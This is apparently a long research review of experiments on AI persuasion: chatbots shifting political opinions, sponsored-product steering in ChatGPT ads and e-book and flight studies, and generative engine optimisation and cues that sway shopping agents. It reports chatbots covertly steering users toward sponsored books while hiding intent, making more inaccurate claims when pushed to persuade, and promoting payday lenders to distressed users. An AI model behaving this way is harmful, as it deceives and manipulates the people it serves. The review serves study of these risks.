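*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs, for nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each change added to the effect on average agreement, on a 0–100 scale.

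| Change | Effect on persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 to +3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently | +3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, on open models | +2.3 |
| An instruction to use many facts and much evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | +1.6 |
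| Information about the person | +0.4 |

At each turn, the chatbot writes at least 12 possible replies and sends the one that a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicts will change the person's opinion most. This method raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, at least matching GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. It added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to one another.

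A group without much money could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot. Making a model larger is expensive and adds less persuasiveness. The 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the 3.2-point gain that Hackenburg and colleagues predict from 100 times as much computation.

Personalisation made little difference, even when the models received a person's age, party and written reasons for their view. In Poland, too, withholding participants' answers from the AI did not reliably make it less persuasive. These findings support the American result that Petrova described from *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025). Unlike that study, the much larger British experiments found a clear advantage for conversation over a single message.

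The best predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims. Across the different instructions given to the models, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The models were less persuasive when asked to tell stories or appeal to moral values than when asked for facts.

### Persuasion and accuracy

When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the old one. An LLM with web access rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

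By one estimate, a chatbot that combined the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for a typical setting. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in a typical setting. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts in a few minutes runs short of true ones. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is also not fixed, since training models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

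Listeners are unlikely to catch the errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A campaign that cares only about changing opinions therefore has little reason to spend money on accuracy.

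In the election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates also made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though Lin and colleagues' standard instructions told the AI to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge.

### Direct comparisons with campaign advertisements

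The comparison of Lin and colleagues' chatbots with advertisements relies on separate studies with different participants. Chen and colleagues tested both in the same experiments. In the first, a teacher in a three-minute video and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, in a conversation both argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. In the second, which covered three issues, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

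Newer chatbots did better than an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models in August 2025 with 12,988 people. On college fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the effects were 13.6 points for the chatbots and 5.9 for the advertisement. The minimum wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants.

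The researchers attribute the improvement to more capable models, but the instructions also changed. The earlier chatbots followed training material for canvassers, which emphasises listening and building rapport. The later ones were told either simply to persuade or to use information, and typically wrote 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 for the earlier ones. In the British experiments, canvassing techniques worked worse than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as it could, so better instructions may explain much of the gain.

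Claude was generally the most persuasive model and xAI's Grok the least, but the differences were modest. On college fees, Claude raised support by 22.4 points and Grok by 18.8. Asking the models for facts and evidence made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 less so (12.7 points instead of 17.1), so the best strategy for one model may not suit another.

A conversation also takes far more of a voter's time. Reading 614 words takes longer than watching a 30-second video, and the voter also has to type replies. The advertisement may well be more persuasive per minute of attention.

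### Expert persuaders and real petitions

Chatbots also persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, though the canvassers had to type instead of talking on a doorstep.

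Most of the AI's advantage came from its speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Getting someone to act is different from changing their opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 British adults talk to chatbots that either argued for one of eight real petitions or discussed a neutral topic. To sign, people had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

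The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the chatbot to give information about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but it increased signatures the least of eight approaches (16.2 points). A mixture of techniques, such as emotional appeals and getting people to plan when and how they would act, increased signatures by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did.

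This suggests that a chatbot might be at least as useful to a campaign for mobilising supporters as for converting opponents. But signing a petition straight after a conversation takes much less effort than voting weeks later. In the American election experiment, supporters who talked to their own candidate's chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than supporters who talked to the other side's, but nobody checked whether they voted. Researchers did check turnout in the trial of Acronym's advertisements, and found only very small effects.

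### The cost of a conversation

These experiments mostly measure whether people accept a message, the second of the two steps that Chen and colleagues describe. To include the first step, receiving the message, the researchers divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that reaching them would change their opinion for at least a month.

The chatbot estimate uses the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. The advertisement estimate also starts from 5 points, but assumes that only 1% of the effect would survive outside a survey, the lowest of the 12 experts' guesses. That leaves 0.05 points, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 viewers. At $50 per thousand viewers, the advertisement costs $100 per persuaded voter.

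| Method | Cost per person | Assumed effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, the same with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, recruiting from a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is someone who came to support a policy, not someone who changed their vote.

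The estimate depends heavily on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues reduced the advertisement's survey effect by 99% but did not reduce the chatbot's, which they acknowledge could overstate the chatbot's efficacy. If 14% of the advertisement's effect survived, which is the experts' median guess, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot is cheaper only if less than about 2% survives. That is possible, since field trials of political advertising often find almost no effect, but the same trials give reason to expect a chatbot's effect to shrink as well. Even if newer chatbots are about twice as persuasive as advertisements, they would cost more than $20 per persuaded voter.

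Chatbots are also harder to use on a large scale. The survey panel has about 110,000 active American users, so recruiting from it would persuade at most 5,500 voters. Showing the Meta advertisement with the $1 reward to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 voters, assuming that people who click on an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants. Chen and colleagues doubt that assumption because the transcripts suggest that people from the survey panel were more willing to engage.

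Voters may also resent being approached. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to judge descriptions of campaign outreach by either a person or a chatbot, with the aim of either informing or persuading. People found outreach by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. An openly persuasive aim had similar effects. But people were not consistently less willing to take part when the partner was a chatbot, so using one may harm a campaign's reputation more than its response rate. Participants were also judging conversations they had only imagined. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that said it was an AI was just as persuasive as one that claimed to be human.

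### If people's usual chatbot did the persuading

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. If one of those chatbots argued for a candidate, nobody would have to pay to start the conversation. Chen and colleagues spent about $0.05 per conversation on running the model, so if their 5-point effect held, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from at least $48 to about $1. The limit on scale would mostly disappear too.

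The effect per conversation could be larger or smaller than in the election experiments. According to Nature's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Nature Asia, 2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write that in the American experiment they told participants the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. If so, the experiment is a fairly good imitation of a trusted assistant that secretly takes sides, and its small effect on preferences between Harris and Trump is the relevant estimate. Votes on obscure ballot measures would be easier to influence.

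However, users would notice a chatbot that argued as hard as the ones in these experiments. Someone who asked when the polls close and received 300 words in favour of one candidate might complain or switch to a competitor. To avoid notice, the chatbot would have to make fewer claims, and would probably lose much of its advantage over an advertisement. Shu and colleagues found that accurate but slanted history texts had small effects. Those effects may be a better guide to such a chatbot's influence.

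A familiar chatbot could also repeat its slant for months. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form relationships with them. But their experiments tested only single conversations, mostly with people using the chatbot for the first time.

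## Can a chatbot steer purchases towards a sponsor?

ChatGPT already shows ads, but OpenAI keeps them out of the chatbot's answers and away from conversations about politics. Researchers have tested a stronger form of advertising, in which a chatbot promotes a sponsor's product as part of its advice.

### Advertisements below the answer

According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI began showing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. Logged-in adults see them on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. More expensive plans have no advertisements, and free users can turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

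ChatGPT relies heavily on the conversation to choose advertisements, so someone who asks for recipes may see one for meal kits. It compares what the user seems to want with each advertisement's text, the page it links to and any hints from the advertiser about suitable conversations. If the user allows personalisation, it also uses past chats and the advertisements they have interacted with. If they decline, it adds only a few details such as general location and type of device, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*.

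When several advertisements fit, an auction chooses between them. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. In the standard form of such an auction, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. In an invented example, a bookshop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5 and a furniture shop bids $5 with a relevance of 0.2. The bookshop wins by 1.5 to 1.0 and pays about $2, because $2 × 0.5 equals the furniture shop's 1.0.

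The winner's card appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a name, logo, headline, short description and picture. OpenAI labels it as sponsored, but the label has become easier to miss. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with prominent "sponsored" text at the top to an unboxed design with the label off to the side.

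OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. It has kept the two separate in a newer format, the Sponsored Agent, which it began testing in September 2026. A user who clicks an advertisement can open a separate, labelled chat with an AI agent that represents the business. In OpenAI's example, reported in Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026), someone looking at a dining table could ask the agent whether the table will fit in their room.

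ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads reached 89 countries and that over 100,000 advertisers had ever run a campaign. AdExchanger cites an estimate that about 60,000 were active early that month, so many seem to have tried it and stopped.

Revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August and $2 billion in November. Gupta's *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that the rate briefly reached $3 billion on Cyber Monday, though OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned against reading too much into one day. The November rate was only about 4% of OpenAI's total revenue.

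Google puts advertisements in its AI Overviews but had kept them out of its Gemini chatbot as of January 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic has kept Claude free of advertisements, as Stands' *OpenAI Introduces Ads in ChatGPT* notes.

### A chatbot with orders to sell

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen if a company put the promotion inside the conversation. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from 5,495 Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored. Sponsored books therefore suited readers no better than the rest, and people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

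One group used an ordinary search page, which put two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each search of the catalogue returned five books to the chatbot, one of them sponsored.

In the first chat group, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They warned one of these groups in advance and labeled the promoted books "Sponsored". In the last group, they told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

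| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Chat, told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Chat, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

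Placing sponsored books first made little difference. In the search group, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, which was not reliably different from 20%, and a chatbot that only put sponsored books first did not do reliably better. Telling the chatbot to persuade had a much larger effect, and 61.2% of people then chose a sponsored book. Relative to the search group, the persuasion rate is 100 × (0.612 − 0.224) / (1 − 0.224) = 50%, meaning that the chatbot redirected about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored book. When it was told to hide its intent, it redirected about a quarter. The five models did not differ reliably.

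The chatbots steered readers towards sponsored books partly by talking down the alternatives. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they gave other books caveats and warnings far more often. They almost always used superlatives for the sponsored books, so the study can't show how much these helped. Among the techniques that varied, caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them best predicted that a reader would choose a sponsored book, followed by claims that a sponsored book suited the reader's tastes. But the models chose when to use these techniques, so the link may not be causal, as some conversations may have encouraged both more caveats and more agreement from the reader.

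Outright falsehoods were rare. A chatbot can steer a shopper without lying by being enthusiastic about one book and lukewarm about four others, and the shopper would find it hard to object to any single sentence.

### What shoppers noticed and what they kept

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. In the group that faced open persuasion without labels, only 22.3% reported any bias, but those who did identified the sponsored books with an average accuracy of 80.1%.

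Salvi and colleagues also asked participants to choose between keeping their book and taking $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with it would have taken the money.

That conclusion seems too strong. If dozens of novels would suit a reader about equally well, steering the reader to a sponsored one does not make the book worth less to them. Most people also preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot almost everyone preferred $2. Participants had to choose something, but few cared much which book they got, and steering is probably easiest in that situation.

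The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion. Only about a third had kept it the first time, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds, enough that a shop might worry about being found out.

(The participants never received their e-books. A logistical problem that arose after the experiment led the researchers to pay them the retail price instead, which cannot have affected choices already made.)

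### The "Sponsored" label

Many disclosure rules rely on labels, so the group that saw them is perhaps the most important for policy. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, but this difference could be due to chance. The published standard errors are compatible with no reduction, or with one of up to about 12 percentage points. This comparison is also a little weaker than the others because the labelled condition ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different recruits. Labels may well help somewhat, but even a 12-point reduction would leave the chatbot far more effective than a search page at steering people towards sponsored products.

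The warned group's average detection score was only 35.1%, even though its members had seen the word "Sponsored" next to the books. The question was about bias, so someone who read the label and still thought the advice was fair would have scored zero. The chatbots sometimes even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. After the full explanation, warned participants changed their minds as often as those who had received no warning, so the label had apparently shown them that somebody had paid but not that the payment had shaped the advice.

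Tang, Shin and colleagues ran an earlier experiment with 179 people, *GenAI Advertising* (2024), in which a chatbot put personalised product advertisements into its answers. Some participants saw labelled advertisements, some unlabelled ones and some none. People had trouble spotting the advertisements and gave higher ratings to answers with unlabelled ones. When they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. The groups were small, with about 60 people in each, but the pattern is similar to the one in the e-book study, with people accepting the advice until they learn about the payment and then resenting it.

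### Asking for a comparison

Users may be able to protect themselves better by changing what they ask for. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most of 23 models, when told to favour sponsors, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The researchers measured only what the models recommended, and no human shoppers took part.

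Each model was told to act as a booking assistant for a travel site with sponsoring airlines. A simulated customer wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 and an unsponsored one with a similar schedule for $500–700. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53.0%.

These rates are rather rough because another LLM judged what each reply recommended. When two other LLMs judged the same replies from the ten downloadable models, the rates were 65% and 71%.

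Maier and colleagues then tested short requests added to the customer's message. The most effective was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the downloadable models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The rate for the downloadable models stayed below 2% whichever LLM read the replies.

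The table may not have helped much. The request also told the assistant to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was always much more expensive, so any model that followed the instruction would reject it. Asking for the cheapest flight without a table worked almost as well (2.4% and 6.5%). Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser, with no rule for choosing, left the rate at 20.1% and 16.5%.

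Customers who know what they want can therefore say so and mostly avoid the sponsor's influence. This works for flights but would help less with novels, where no listed attribute determines which is best. It also depends on customers suspecting that the chatbot is steering them, and few of the e-book readers did.

The models responded much more to the customer's wealth than to the site's commission. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by 78 to 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points. If shopping assistants behaved like this, wealthier customers would bear most of the cost of the steering.

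In a separate test, the simulated customer said they were in financial distress, and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans that are typically very expensive. The downloadable models promoted the lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts include any reply that mentioned the lenders, but after checking 30 replies, the researchers estimated that negative mentions inflated the count by less than 2%.

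Maier and colleagues conclude that comparison requests cannot protect people in financial distress, because they are in no position to shop around. But the study did not test a comparison request on payday loans, so it might work there too. The more serious problem is that the models did not refuse the instruction, though most of them were small or old, and newer commercial models may behave better.

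### From the experiments to real shops

There is no public evidence that any company gives its chatbot the instructions that Salvi and colleagues used. OpenAI says it does the opposite. The advertisements it sells have had modest results so far. Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026) describes a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze on data from online shops. In that data, 0.37% of visits from ChatGPT advertisements ended in a purchase, compared with 1.17% of visits from Google search advertisements. For American advertisers, a ChatGPT visit brought in $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a Google visit.

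At those rates, a typical shop that paid even $2 for each ChatGPT click would lose money unless its customers bought again. Winners of the auction usually pay less than their maximum bid, and businesses such as software companies or banks may earn much more from each customer than a shop does. Still, an advertising executive said in Digiday's article *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format* that for the most part the return "just hasn't been there".

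Weak sales from ad cards below a chatbot's answers are consistent with the e-book experiment. These cards are more like the chat group in which the sponsored book only came first, which barely changed what people chose. The effect was large only when the chatbot itself argued for the product, and OpenAI has promised not to sell that kind of promotion.

Links from AI systems as a whole perform much better than ChatGPT's ads. On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to American shops from AI sources were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits, according to Adobe data in Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). The two comparisons use different baselines, and Adobe sells a product that helps brands monitor their appearance in AI answers. Some of these shoppers may also have decided what to buy before they asked, as eBay's regular customers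 had, so neither figure shows how many sales the AI caused. But if people buy more readily on a chatbot's recommendation than from an ad beneath it, a place in the answer is worth more to sellers than the ad space OpenAI sells, and OpenAI would lose revenue by keeping its promise.

The Sponsored Agent is the real product closest to the persuasion experiment. It promotes a business in conversation, much as the labelled chatbot did, but users know from the start whose agent they are talking to. OpenAI has not published the agents' sales results. A shop's agent has fewer chances to use the techniques that best predicted sponsored choices, because it has no reason to list a competitor's table and then describe it without enthusiasm. It may still favour the shop's more profitable tables over its cheaper ones.

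In November 2026, OpenAI began letting American online businesses publish similar agents free of charge. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* reports that OpenAI builds each agent from the business's instructions and product list, and that the business sees only the themes of the conversations. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetisation, said that having an agent does not raise a business in ChatGPT's recommendations. He also said early tests of the paid version had shown "promising results", particularly in how deeply customers engaged with the agents, though deeper engagement is not evidence that they bought more.

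## Can sellers and propagandists steer the AI systems that rank and choose?

A seller can influence what a chatbot recommends without a deal with the chatbot's owner. AI systems learn from text that other people wrote, and many also search the web before answering, so anyone who publishes web pages can try to change the answers.

Sellers have long used search engine optimisation, which means writing and arranging web pages so that they rank higher in search results. A high rank is worth less when many people read the AI summary and never open the links, so sellers now also want the AI system to retrieve their page, cite it and describe their product favourably. Marketers call efforts to achieve this generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

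### The 40% figure

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, the top five Google results and asked for an answer with citations. They then had an LLM rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways and compared the answers. Their main measure was the page's share of the answer, based on the number of words in the sentences that cited it, with earlier sentences counting for more.

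An unchanged page had an average share of 19.3%, about what each of five pages would get by chance. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and adding references to 24.6%. Repeating words from the question, an old search engine tactic, lowered it to 17.7%.

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is the source of the popular claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026) objects in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, that people often present this as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The researchers who measured the rise had already put the page among the five that the model read, which is the hard part for most websites. They also did little to make sure that the added statistics were true.

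The five pages' shares always add up to 100%, so one page could gain only if another lost. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the fifth page's share more than doubled and the first page's fell by 30%. They saw this as good news for small websites, which rarely reach the top of Google's results.

### Later tests

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewriting methods on more than 1,900 questions about products, news and other subjects. By Martinez's count, only 3 of the 54 combinations of method and subject reliably improved a page's place among the citations. Moving a page up the list the model received worked much better than rewriting it. The gains from rewriting also shrank as the same method was applied to more competing pages.

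Rewriting a page can backfire. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the whole process, in which a search system picks pages from a large collection, re-sorts them and passes the best to the LLM. According to Martinez, rewriting only the main text made pages about 9% less likely to appear in the first 20 results and about 6% less likely to be cited.

A rewrite that makes an LLM more likely to cite a page can still make the page appear in fewer answers, if the search system retrieves it less often. Suppose the search system retrieves a page for 20% of relevant questions, and the LLM cites it in half of those cases. The page then appears in 10% of answers. If a rewrite raises the citation rate to 60% but cuts the retrieval rate to 15%, the page appears in only 9%.

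In the most recent test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product as web pages, all with the same specifications and nearly the same price. One version kept the original description and reviews, and each of the other five was rewritten with a different GEO method. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the pages and rank the products.

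The most successful method, CORE, has an LLM rank the competing products, revises the text in response, and repeats. ChatGPT ranked CORE's version first for 76.3% of brands, Grok for 67.5% and Gemini for 66.3%, compared with about 17% expected by chance. But Claude, which received the same text directly, gave CORE's version the worst average rank and most often ranked the original first.

The results also depended on how the researchers presented the links. On ChatGPT, CORE's version came first for 93.8% of brands with the links in one order and 73.8% with the order reversed. On Gemini, it came first for 82.5% when the researchers shuffled the links, but for less than 30% in either of two fixed orders. Order alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so Gemini may also have behaved differently from one run to the next.

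The experiment makes GEO look easier than it is. The researchers told the chatbots which pages to open, so the products didn't have to compete with the rest of the web to be retrieved. The rewritten text also included customer reviews, which a real seller couldn't rewrite without faking them. CORE had also used ChatGPT's own rankings to improve its text before the final test.

There is even less evidence that GEO brings in customers. Martinez describes a study of one website whose owners had optimised some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages rose 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT. A controlled estimate of the effect was a 1.8-fold increase, but a stricter check could not rule out chance.

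### Brands that models recommend unprompted

Malthouse and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories, with web search off so that the models could draw only on their training. They made each request 40 times per model, which gave 240 lists per category.

In three categories, essentially every list named the same five brands, and mainly the order varied. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi filled the lists of cordless drills. The other two categories were cruise lines and cat food. Several well-known brands never appeared, including Black+Decker and Craftsman drills, Braun and Philips coffee makers, and L.L.Bean hiking jackets.

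The models did not simply favour the best-known brands; for drills and jackets, they leaned towards expensive ones. Across all categories, a brand's Google search volume was the best predictor of how prominently the models recommended it, ahead of advertising spending and news coverage. That doesn't show that more searches would lead to more recommendations, since a good product could cause both.

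Adding details about the buyer to the request helped some of the missing brands. Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists when the request described a hobbyist with a limited budget, but L.L.Bean still appeared in only 5% for similar requests about jackets. When the researchers used phrases from the brands' own marketing, both brands appeared in more than 80% of lists. The models therefore had information about these brands but rarely listed them for an ordinary shopper.

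The problem is worse for new companies. Martinez describes a study of 112 startups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3% of answers to general questions about what to use.

### Shopping agents

An AI shopping agent compares products for a user and may also buy one. It can read a whole page at once, unlike Expedia's customers, so it should be harder to influence through layout.

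Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that layout still affects what AI agents buy. They built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row but preferred different columns. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top had about the same effect as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they also favoured some positions in a plain text list.

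Badges also affected the agents' choices. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the rate to 20–43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to 8–9%. The agents therefore slightly penalised paid promotion, unlike the chatbots in the e-book experiment, which were instructed to favour it. In a real shop, sponsored products usually also get a better position, which could easily outweigh the penalty.

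Sellers can change descriptions more easily than badges. Allouah and colleagues had an LLM rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, but three quarters of the rewrites had no reliable effect. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover.

### The price of a sentence

How often an agent chooses a product is a poor measure of a sales pitch's strength, because almost any small advantage can settle the choice between two otherwise identical products. The October 2026 audit *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo) therefore measured a pitch's strength in money.

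Researchers showed a model two closely matched headphones or coffee machines and added one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the model recommended it only half the time. They called the premium at that point the sentence's price equivalent. They balanced which product came first and which had the sentence, and ran 113,472 trials on seven models.

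The table gives price equivalents for headphones, as a percentage of the price.

| Sentence about the product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
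| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 9 of 10 buyers keep it (rival: 1 of 10 returns it) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

A claim of 10,000 customers was worth about $17 to GPT-4o on a $130 pair of headphones. A claim that few were left in stock was worth much less, even though GPT-4o chose the scarce product 95% of the time at equal prices. It switched to the rival as soon as the scarce one cost about 2% more.

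A model's preference for a best-seller may be reasonable, because popularity can be evidence of quality. The result in the last row of the table is harder to defend, since both sentences state the same fact and GPT-4o still accepted a 22% higher price for the product with the more cheerful one. Relevance also mattered, as a recommendation from "audio experts" was worth about 20% on headphones but only 2% on a coffee machine.

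The figures are a weak basis for comparing how easily different AI models are swayed. In a simple model of choice, the price equivalent is the sentence's effect on the choice divided by the AI model's sensitivity to price, so an AI model that is barely sensitive to price will have a high figure even if the sentence has little effect. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, for example, Amazon's Nova Micro recommended it 44% of the time.

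Each category had only six pairs of products, and Buecheler and colleagues warn that the exact percentages shift by several points when the request is worded differently. GPT-4o is also an old model now. But the agents could not check whether 10,000 people had really bought the headphones, and a newer model would need a way to check such claims to tell an honest seller from a dishonest one.

### Candidates in AI answers

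Political campaigns have started to optimise for AI answers too. The consultancy GPS Impact audited AI answers during the Texas Senate primaries of early 2026. Its chief innovation officer, Mike Gehrke, reports in *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* that only about 13% to 20% of the citations in answers about a candidate were to sources the candidate controlled, such as a campaign website or an official Senate page. Most of the rest were to news outlets, and one frequently cited article was 26 years old.

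AI answers about a candidate can draw on the opponent's allies instead of the candidate's own pages. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, also by Gehrke, describes asking Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do about healthcare. The answer cited none of his own pages. Its sources included a trade union federation and Planned Parenthood, which had both endorsed the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill.

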